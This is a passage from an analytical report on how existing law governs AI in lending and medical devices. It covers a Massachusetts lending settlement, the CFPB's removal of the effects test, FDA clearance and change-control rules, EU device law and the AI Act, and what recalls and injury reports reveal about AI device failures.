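The best public example of a state using older law against an allegedly biased lending model comes from Massachusetts, which has no AI law on lending. On 10 July 2025 the state settled with Earnest, a student loan company, for $2.5 million. According to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), Earnest's model used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different results because former students of one applicant's college had defaulted more often. The state alleged that, for one product, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants.

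The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. A separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The letters to refused applicants were also inaccurate, so applicants could not tell what was wrong with their applications.

In the settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office bases all four allegations on Chapter 93A, the state's general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It also cites the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act for the allegations about inaccurate letters and immigration status, but not for the two about unequal outcomes.

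Supporters of older rules can fairly count this as a success, since the attorney general needed no AI statute to challenge Earnest's choice of variables, its lack of testing and its letters. Besides paying, Earnest agreed to drop the college variable and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly on its compliance. But these duties bind only Earnest. Other lenders have to infer from the settlement what the state expects. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether failing to test a model is unfair under Chapter 93A.

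The case is also relevant to the dispute about human review. The state objected to Earnest's human decisions as well as its model, so giving an employee the final decision would not have solved the problem by itself.

### The end of the federal effects test

For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a lending practice could be unlawful, whatever the lender intended, if it disproportionately hurt a protected group and had no adequate business justification. The test was meant for practices like using the college variable.

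The CFPB proposed removing the test in November 2025 and removed it in a final rule on 22 April 2026. In the rule, which is summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency also asserts that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The change took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which campaigns for borrowers.

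Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair-housing groups and two firms that test lending models for bias filed the first in Washington in May. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC is among the lawyers for the plaintiffs.

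The CFPB has a respectable argument because the Act lacks the wording on which courts usually base disparate-impact claims. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court may well agree with the agency. For now, lenders must follow the amended regulation. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The Fair Housing Act, a separate law under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015, still covers home loans.

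How federal changes affect a state depends on how its law refers to the federal one. Colorado's credit-notice clause is fairly safe because the CFPB did not change what refusal letters must contain, and even if it later cut those requirements, a letter would still have to meet Colorado's own. The Massachusetts allegations about unequal outcomes would also survive because they rested on state law, though a lender might now argue that a practice federal regulators accept cannot be unfair.

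Colorado's repealed clause for banks would have fared worse because it required audits for compliance with discrimination law, and the federal part of those audits would now cover much less.

The new Colorado act has a similar weakness, because it leaves biased outcomes to existing discrimination and consumer law. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, three weeks after the CFPB removed the effects test from the main federal rule on credit. Colorado's discrimination laws remain, but it is less certain how far they cover unintended disparities in ordinary personal loans.

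Insurance is unaffected because Colorado wrote the outcome standard into its own statute. A life insurer there must still test for unintended racial gaps. A bank using similar data to approve personal loans must tell refused applicants about its model, but neither Colorado's AI act nor Regulation B requires it to test for such gaps.

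## How medical device review examines an AI product

Colorado's 2026 act exempts medical devices subject to FDA oversight from its main duties, so patients there depend on what the FDA examines. The scan reader from the European example, which looks for tumours in hospital scans, is a typical AI device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 691 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market by 2023, 531 of them for radiology.

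### From intended use to clearance

The maker first states what the AI product is for, which determines the rules that apply. An FDA rule, reproduced on FindLaw, covers software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion on a scan looks like cancer. Under this rule, the software provides information and the doctor makes the diagnosis. Software intended to send healthy patients home without a radiologist's review would fall outside the rule and would probably need much stronger evidence.

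The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need full approval based on their own evidence. Class II devices must meet "special controls", requirements written for one type of product. The FDA cleared MammoScreen 2.0, a program that reads mammograms, as a class II device (FDA, 2021). Our scan reader would very likely be in the same class.

Most class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier product already lawfully on sale. Of the 691 AI devices, 668 took this route. Another 20 took the De Novo route, which is for new types of device that have no predicate but do not need a full approval.

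A program that reads medical scans is substantially equivalent to its predicate, the older device it is compared with, if the two have the same intended use and the same technology. If the technology differs, the maker has to show that the new program is as safe and effective as the old one and that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question. Suppose the predicate looks for lung tumours using hand-written rules, while the new program uses a neural network trained on 100,000 scans. The FDA can still clear the new program if it has the same purpose and performs about as well in tests.

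The maker does not have to show that patients live longer, or that its reader is as good as the best one on sale. If the predicate misses more tumours in very overweight patients, whose scans are often less clear, a new reader with the same weakness could still count as equivalent unless a special control requires better. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyses plaque in heart arteries, concludes that clearance does not certify that a product benefits patients or that two current products give comparable results.

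Performance testing is the most demanding part. The maker can run the software alone on scans with known diagnoses, but this does not show whether radiologists work better with it. According to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to American radiology rules, health authorities often expect a "fully crossed" reader study. For example, 15 radiologists might each read the same 250 scans, once with the software and once without. Because every radiologist reads every scan both ways, neither an unusually good radiologist nor an easy set of scans can explain a difference between the two sets of readings. The study cannot show how the radiologists will behave after a year of relying on the software.

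The special controls can be specific. In June 2026 the FDA added a rule for software that takes measurements from medical images, listed in the eCFR as *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*. The maker must describe its training data, including important groups of patients, and test the software on separate data with enough cases from each group for a meaningful result. The label must state which patients the maker validated the software on, how well it performed, and where it may fail. An examiner of a bank's lending model has no comparable rule requiring results by group.

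Finally, the maker needs a quality system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release. If a hospital buys new scanners and the AI reader becomes less accurate, the maker has changed nothing, so that trigger does not apply. The maker must still investigate complaints, but only if somebody notices the problem and reports it.

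### Chains of predicates

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), Muehlematter and colleagues traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third came from products without AI "in the first generation", which apparently means that their immediate predicates had no AI. In radiology and haematology, some chains of predicates had included no AI device since 2001.

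The proportion had changed little by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 155 AI devices cleared that year relied on 141 different primary predicates, of which 91 used AI and 50 (35 per cent) did not. All but four of the predicates had come through the 510(k) route, so most of them had also been cleared by comparison with an earlier device.

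A device without AI can be a suitable predicate. If a technician used to measure the heart's volume by tracing its outline on a screen, and a neural network now draws the outline, the maker can check both measurements against the same scans. More worryingly, the 2023 study found that the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology. An image viewer might lead to a program that measures lumps, then to one that marks suspicious lumps, and then to one that decides which patients a radiologist sees first. Even if each step looks small, the chain leads from a program that only displays images to one whose errors can delay a cancer diagnosis.

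Performance could decline in the same way. Suppose the first reader in a chain finds 90 per cent of tumours, and the FDA accepts each new reader if its detection rate is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. The fifth successor could then pass while finding only 80 per cent. FDA reviewers see the test results and could refuse, and a special control could set a minimum rate, but comparing each product only with its predicate would not reveal the total decline. Muehlematter and colleagues recommend that the FDA pay more attention to AI's distinctive characteristics when it decides what counts as equivalent.

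### A test result that does not travel

The public evidence behind these clearances is often thin. In the study of 691 devices, fewer than half the public summaries gave the size of the test sample, and the median among those that did was 300. Only 60 reported an assessment of bias, and 31 described the demographics of the people in the test. The FDA may have seen more than makers published, but a hospital choosing a device has only the published information.

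A sample of 300 may include very few people from any one group. If it contains 30 tumours from Black patients and the reader finds 27, the measured sensitivity for those patients is 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 74 and 97 per cent.

Even an exact result can mislead when a hospital's patients differ from those in the test. Suppose the reader has 90 per cent sensitivity, meaning it flags 90 per cent of people who have the disease, and 90 per cent specificity, meaning it correctly passes 90 per cent of people who do not. The share of positive results that are right also depends on how common the disease is:

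Share right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this to 1,000 scans in three settings.

| Setting | People with the disease | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half with the disease | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Specialist clinic, 10% with the disease | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
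| Screening programme, 1% with the disease | 10 | 9 | 99 | about 8% |

At the screening programme, 11 of every 12 alarms are false. The software is the same and its published sensitivity and specificity are still correct, but radiologists may start to ignore it or send many healthy people for biopsies. A label that names the validated population helps only if the hospital reads it and works out the consequences. Sensitivity and specificity can also change in practice, for instance because tumours are smaller and harder to see in people without symptoms.

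When the FDA asked for ideas on monitoring AI devices in 2025, it noted that makers test many of them mainly on past data, and that such tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave as real conditions change (Medical Device Network, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*).

### Approving changes in advance

A maker normally needs a new clearance before it significantly changes a device. This works reasonably well for a scanner, but a software maker could improve its model several times a year. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews future changes along with the original product, and the maker can then release them without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency updated in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

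1. a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
2. a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing each new version and releasing it
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

UpDoc, a diabetes app, tells patients how much insulin to take under a plan set by their doctor. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc's change plan allows adding Spanish to the app if the new version passes all its tests. The change plan does not allow replacing the fixed dosing formula with a model that learns doses from data, because every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

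UpDoc's plan also allows some riskier changes, such as raising the maximum dose a doctor can set and adding doses for meals. The maker tests these changes itself, so patients' safety depends heavily on whether the testing protocol the FDA approved is strict enough.

Change plans work well for updates the maker chooses to make, but they do not reveal drift caused by new patients or equipment. A maker that builds on another company's model also may not know when that company has changed it.

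### What the FDA does not review

Congress took some medical software out of the FDA's remit in 2016. The agency explains how it reads that law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued in January. Software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
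3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not make the decision itself.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation.

Our scan reader fails the first condition, so it cannot use the exclusion, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) confirms. Tools for patients and their carers also generally remain devices, according to CITI Program, a provider of research training. But a program that reads a doctor's notes, suggests a drug and shows the relevant guideline passage may not need FDA review.

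Under the January guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) argues that most existing policies survive and that the change is not fundamentally deregulatory. Both can be true, because a modest change in wording can let many products avoid review if makers design them to fit it. The FDA made the change without seeking public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size.

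The exclusion relies on the doctor to catch the program's errors. But a doctor with ten minutes for each patient may accept a plausible suggestion without checking it against the guideline, and nobody outside the company may ever have measured how often the program is wrong.

General chatbots fall outside review because the law defines a device by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease, and a company that sells a general assistant does not claim that purpose. MedTech Dive reports that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health. States have begun to act on their own, and Illinois banned AI-provided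 therapy in August 2025.

People use chatbots for therapy advice on a very large scale, even when that is not the product's stated purpose, and device law handles this badly. A company that carefully tests a therapy app and advertises it as treatment is subject to FDA oversight, but a company whose chatbot gives the same advice without any medical claim usually is not.

It is less clear whether FDA review covers tools that a hospital builds for itself. Software written by a hospital can still be a device, but the 510(k) requirement applies to products that a maker puts into commercial distribution, and FDA rules exempt practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice. The agency has had little success with a similar problem, the regulation of tests that laboratories develop in-house. Citeline's *A Brave New World* notes that the FDA issued a rule to regulate these tests, then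 rescinded it a year and four months later. A hospital is therefore often the only examiner of its own prediction model. An ethicist at New York University told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres scrutinise AI tools heavily, but a small rural hospital is unlikely to have the staff to do the same.

### Generative AI

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. The agency's parent department told MedTech Dive that none of them was a generative AI device. But according to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June that its app was the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing language models.

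The two statements may use different definitions. Steptoe explains that in UpDoc's app, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed formula calculates the dose. The department may be counting only devices in which generative AI performs the medical task itself.

The FDA's summary of UpDoc's clearance shows how little a predicate comparison can reveal about a language model. It compares UpDoc with an earlier insulin program called d-Nav, and the only difference in its comparison table is the list of insulins each supports. The summary does not mention a language model, and its entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable". UpDoc did submit software tests and studies showing that patients and clinicians could use the app safely. But if the model records a blood sugar reading of 150 when the patient said 115, a correct formula will still give the wrong dose unless the app asks the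 patient to confirm the number. The public summary does not report how often such errors occurred in testing.

The FDA has moved slowly towards its own rules for generative AI devices. It held advisory meetings on them in November 2024 and November 2025, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In August 2026 it published a discussion paper rather than guidance. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the paper, states that the paper does not change policy or address whether the FDA has the legal authority for the ideas in it.

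Under the FDA discussion paper's approach, the amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice count as less directive.

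Nobody can test every conversation a patient might have with the software, so the FDA is considering a method that resembles how doctors qualify. The software would first go through benchmark tests in up to ten areas, including resisting hidden instructions, understanding different accents and, for agents, stopping for human approval before an irreversible action. The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example by running the software silently alongside normal care and comparing its answers with the doctors' decisions. These tests would address attacks and unintended actions much more directly than a comparison with an older device.

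The most contested proposal is to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports it. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also points out that early studies can bankrupt a small company.

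The argument about detection is sound, but any harm that monitoring detects has already happened to patients. The trade seems reasonable for software whose mistakes are visible and easy to correct, such as a draft report that a radiologist edits. It is much riskier for software that tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital, because someone it wrongly reassures may die before any monitoring report arrives. Lenz, an adviser on device regulation, notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before and has been reluctant to make them in practice. Lenz also points out that the paper does not explain how makers should define, before testing, what a generative device must achieve.

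Responsibility for the underlying model is another problem. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, but its maker may know little about a language model it rents. The paper suggests that model developers could voluntarily send the agency confidential files on their models for device makers to cite, but developers with little interest in medicine may not do so.

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate the tools. That is fair for testing before sale, but a hospital will often be the first to see that a tool works badly on its own patients.

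Binding answers could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in April 2019 and did not finish its guidance on change plans until December 2024. Meanwhile, a pilot programme called TEMPO exempts some digital products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data from real use. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

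### What the AI Act adds to European device law

In Europe, which has no equivalent of 510(k) clearance, the maker of a scan reader must show that the reader itself meets the device regulation's safety and performance requirements, although it can sometimes use clinical data from an equivalent product. The maker needs clinical evidence, a risk management process, a technical file, a plan for monitoring the product after sale and, for software of this kind, an assessment by a notified body. It must also report serious incidents.

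In June 2025 the EU's groups of device and AI authorities jointly published answers to questions about how these rules fit with the AI Act (European Commission, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). Being high-risk under the Act does not put a device in a higher class under device law, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026). The guidance also covers changes a maker plans in advance. The AI Act has its own version of the American change plan, under which a change the maker specified in the original assessment does not count as a substantial modification.

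MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, says the Act does not raise the standards that device law already sets. NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), an interpretation of the joint guidance, instead lists data governance, transparency, human oversight and monitoring after sale among the Act's new requirements. The manufacturers' claim is more accurate for some of these duties than for others.

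The two laws overlap on data governance. Device law requires evidence that the finished reader works on its intended patients, and Article 10 of the AI Act also requires the maker to check the training data. Suppose 95 per cent of the training scans came from one make of scanner. A good clinical evaluation might reveal the problem, but only if enough of the test scans came from other makes. A check under Article 10 should reveal it earlier, whichever scans are used for testing. The American rule on image-measuring software shows that device regulators can write a similar duty themselves, so this is a reason to add the duty to device law, but not necessarily to have two laws.

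The manufacturers' case is strongest on human oversight. Device law already requires makers to reduce the risk of use errors, taking account of users' training and working conditions. An image-reading tool that presents its findings to a radiologist, comes with a clear account of its limits and leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist would also satisfy much of Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act adds an explicit duty to design for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A careful maker would treat such misplaced trust as a use error anyway, but a notified body could more easily insist that the design address it under the Act.

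The Act's clearest addition is the logging duty in Article 12, which has no general counterpart in the device regulation. Suppose the software finds nothing on a scan, and six months later a tumour turns out to have been visible on it. Device law requires the maker to investigate a serious incident, but unless the software kept a record, the investigator may be unable to establish which version read the scan or whether it received all the images. Much hospital software already keeps such records, so for many makers the duty would add little work.

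## What recalls and injury reports show about AI medical devices

Once an AI scan reader is on sale, the FDA relies mostly on others to report its failures. The public records of those failures are the best available evidence of which AI failures device law catches at that stage.

### How a fault reaches the FDA

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries linked to its device, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. It normally has 30 days, or five working days if it has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions that hurt nobody. Individual doctors and patients can report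 if they choose.

The FDA has long published these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A report names the device, classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and describes what happened. It also has fields for the date, the place and the reporter's occupation. The database does not show how often people used the device without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

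In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for adverse event reports on all the products it regulates, which was due to replace MAUDE in May. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a system that updates in near real time, draws charts and includes reports dating back to 1986. Reporting requirements have not changed, so researchers can search existing reports more easily but will still lack those that were never filed.

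Recalls are the other public sign of problems with a device. Manufacturers start most of them voluntarily, and the FDA then classifies them by severity. A recalled device often stays in the hospital, because a recall can consist of a warning letter and a software update.

### Errors that nobody reports

Suppose a hospital uses an AI reader on 10,000 screening scans a year, and 100 of them show a tumour. The reader finds 90 and misses 10. Radiologists spot seven of those ten and override the software. Those seven patients aren't harmed, so the hospital doesn't have to report the errors. The other three patients go home undiagnosed. A doctor who finds their tumours a year later may assume they were too small to see on the first scan. Unless someone checks the original scans, nobody learns that the reader was wrong.

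An AI tool that reads scans could start missing 20 tumours a year after a hospital buys new scanners. If radiologists catch 14 of them, six patients go home with undetected tumours, and the FDA may still receive no reports.

Even someone who notices an error may not think of it as a malfunction. If a device is labelled as having 90 per cent sensitivity, it is working as described when it misses one tumour in ten. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80 per cent chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That estimate may be accurate, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, but somebody would have to look at all 100 results together to see this, and MAUDE collects events one at a time.

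Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless. They have no duty to tell anyone, and the manufacturer may go on believing that the tool helps.

### Most reports concern a few products

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 63 per cent of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app (275). They state that fewer than five devices produced over 98 per cent of the reports, but their breakdown by product code does not support that figure, since the four largest codes add up to 82 per cent. Either way, most of the devices had no reports.

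These counts are a poor guide to danger. Some users of the glucose monitor had made mistakes, such as using expired test strips, and its manufacturer may report problems more diligently than others do. A remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The classifications are unreliable too. Both deaths in the sample were of people who used the glucose monitor, but neither report attributed the death to it. In another report, a patient's heart scan analysis came back negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment for chest pain. The company recorded an injury, then found that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

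None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for medical devices in general. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for devices in general. Location matters for AI because performance depends on local patients and equipment. Without the location, a researcher looking at five similar errors cannot tell whether they came from five hospitals or from one with new scanners.

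Reuters later counted at least 1,401 reports that the FDA received between 2021 and October 2025 about products on its list of AI devices (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, 2026). At least 115 of them, or 8 per cent, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many of the rest may concern ordinary faults, but a nurse who sees a wrong measurement may not know that an algorithm produced it.

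### What was wrong with the recalled devices

Manufacturers have recalled 5.8 per cent of AI devices, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. This is lower than the rate for 510(k) devices without AI.

Recalls of AI devices tend to come early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, counting each device separately when one recall covered several. Forty-three per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the figure for 510(k) devices in general.

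Part of that difference could be an artefact, because many AI devices are too new to have had their later recalls, which inflates the share of early ones. But Lee and colleagues also estimated the risk of a first recall using a method that allows for this, and found that it was 3.4 per cent after one year and 8.2 per cent after five. About two-fifths of the five-year risk therefore fell in the first year. This suggests that AI device recalls do cluster early, though the comparison with other devices is less certain.

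Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues examined more device characteristics in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (June 2026), which followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
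|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study were about three times as likely to be recalled, which fits the earlier finding. But devices combining software with hardware were almost six times as likely to be recalled as software alone. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for all the characteristics together, devices with hardware still had about 4.5 times the risk of recall. Devices lacking information about a clinical study had 1.4 times the risk, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 3.5, so there may be no effect. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. Better validation may well prevent recalls, but these two studies are weaker evidence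 for that than their summaries suggest.

Neither study establishes how often the AI itself was at fault. Lee and colleagues classed 109 of the 182 recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors, which could come from a badly calibrated sensor as well as a failing model. Ren and colleagues found that the most common problems reported with the recalled devices concerned how people used the device (12 devices), how its software ran (11) and what results it gave (10). They take the usage problems as a sign of AI's special safety challenges, but the same problem code could cover both a doctor who trusted a wrong prediction and one who pressed the wrong button. Two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, so ordinary faults probably explain many of the recalls.

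Ren and colleagues also searched for warnings in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some warnings may exist under a different product name. Manufacturers may also have found many of the faults through their own testing and complaint handling, which would count in favour of the existing quality rules.

### The TruDi navigation system

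TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device. By then TruDi had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By November 2025 the FDA had received reports of at least 100 more malfunctions and other adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people.

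Most of the reported injuries allegedly happened because TruDi showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one reported case, fluid from around the brain leaked from a patient's nose, and in another, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, and both sued in Texas. One of them alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, partly because a court order protects the evidence.

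Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. It also said the reports showed only that surgeons had been using a TruDi system when something went wrong.

Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but nobody has published how many operations used it. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation may not have changed. The FDA can also receive several reports about one incident, and publicity can prompt people to report.

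According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. The reported errors mostly concern the instrument's location, which the system could get wrong without any fault in the learned model. A similar error led to a recall in 2019, two years before the AI was added. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0825-2020* (2020), a copy of FDA data, describes how calibration faults in TruDi suction instruments made the system display the tip's orientation wrongly.

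A second recall followed in September 2023. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 units that displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA lists a software design change as the cause, and the possible harms include fluid leaks and skull base damage. Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the curette with the system until they installed a new software version. The FDA's entry does not mention AI, and both stroke patients were having a balloon procedure, so the recall does not show what caused their strokes.

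To separate the AI's effect from that of the rest of the system, an investigator would need the data that TruDi recorded during each operation. The investigator could then run that data through the software with and without the machine learning, and compare the displayed positions with the patient's scans. The lawsuits might eventually produce such evidence. In February 2026 a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in what appears to be one of these lawsuits to resolve a disclosure dispute themselves, according to Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026).

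### A sepsis model that skipped device review

Many American hospitals use Epic's patient record software, which included a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic supplied the model without FDA clearance, so hospitals had little besides the company's own figures to judge it by.

Wong and colleagues independently tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospitals and published the results in 2021, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis. It therefore missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight flagged stays were false alarms. The model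 scored 0.63 on a standard measure of ranking ability, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Those results come from the first version of the model at one health system. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. That year the FDA said in guidance that it regarded software that warns of sepsis as a device, and in April 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis. The federal health department also began requiring certain predictive tools in certified record software to come with something like a nutrition label, which Babic and colleagues suggest the FDA could copy. The department proposed dropping that requirement in December 2025.

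Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the FDA's lighter approach to software that clinicians can check for themselves. That approach would probably not cover a sepsis score whose reasoning clinicians can't see.

Device review might have exposed the model's weakness before sale if the FDA had required testing on patients from enough hospitals. Injury reports probably would not have exposed it, because in each of the 1,709 missed cases doctors either recognised sepsis anyway or recognised it late, and late diagnosis was common long before the software existed. The researchers found the problem because they had the model's scores and the outcomes for every patient.

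### Bias, drift and overreliance

To detect bias, an investigator has to compare error rates between groups of patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so raises more false alarms for paler patients. An investigator could not detect this pattern even from a thousand reports of false alarms without also knowing how many patients of each skin tone the program had assessed correctly.

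Detecting drift requires repeating the same measurement over time. The number of reports per year is a bad substitute because it also depends on how many people use the device and how willing they are to report, as the TruDi figures illustrate. A change in a hospital's patients is not itself a reportable event.

Overreliance is harder still to identify, because it looks like human error. If a radiologist accepts an AI tool's result that a scan is clear, the radiologist is still responsible for the final reading, and the hospital may treat a missed tumour as the radiologist's mistake. Medtronic attributed some reported failures of its AI heart monitors to "user confusion". Babic and colleagues cite a study of reports from 2015 to 2021, in which Correia and others found that user errors and the way people apply AI devices are particularly likely to cause harm. But MAUDE cannot show how often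 misplaced trust was the cause.

Device law does catch visible faults. Somebody noticed that the heart platform's alerts were not arriving and that TruDi showed the curette in the wrong place, and hospitals got a warning and a fix for TruDi. But the number of reports would be low whether bias, drift and overreliance were rare or common, so a low number is not evidence that they are rare.

### Monitoring devices in use

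The FDA has acknowledged part of this problem. Its draft guidance of January 2025 states that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) proposes no policy but asks what companies and hospitals measure in practice, where they get their data, what triggers a closer look, and how users' behaviour changes a device's performance over time.

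Manufacturers mostly replied that existing controls are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that they pointed to their duties under the FDA's quality rules to gather feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. Those duties would work for a fault like TruDi's but would do little about the AI reader that misses twice as many tumours, because people can't report a missed tumour if they don't know it exists.

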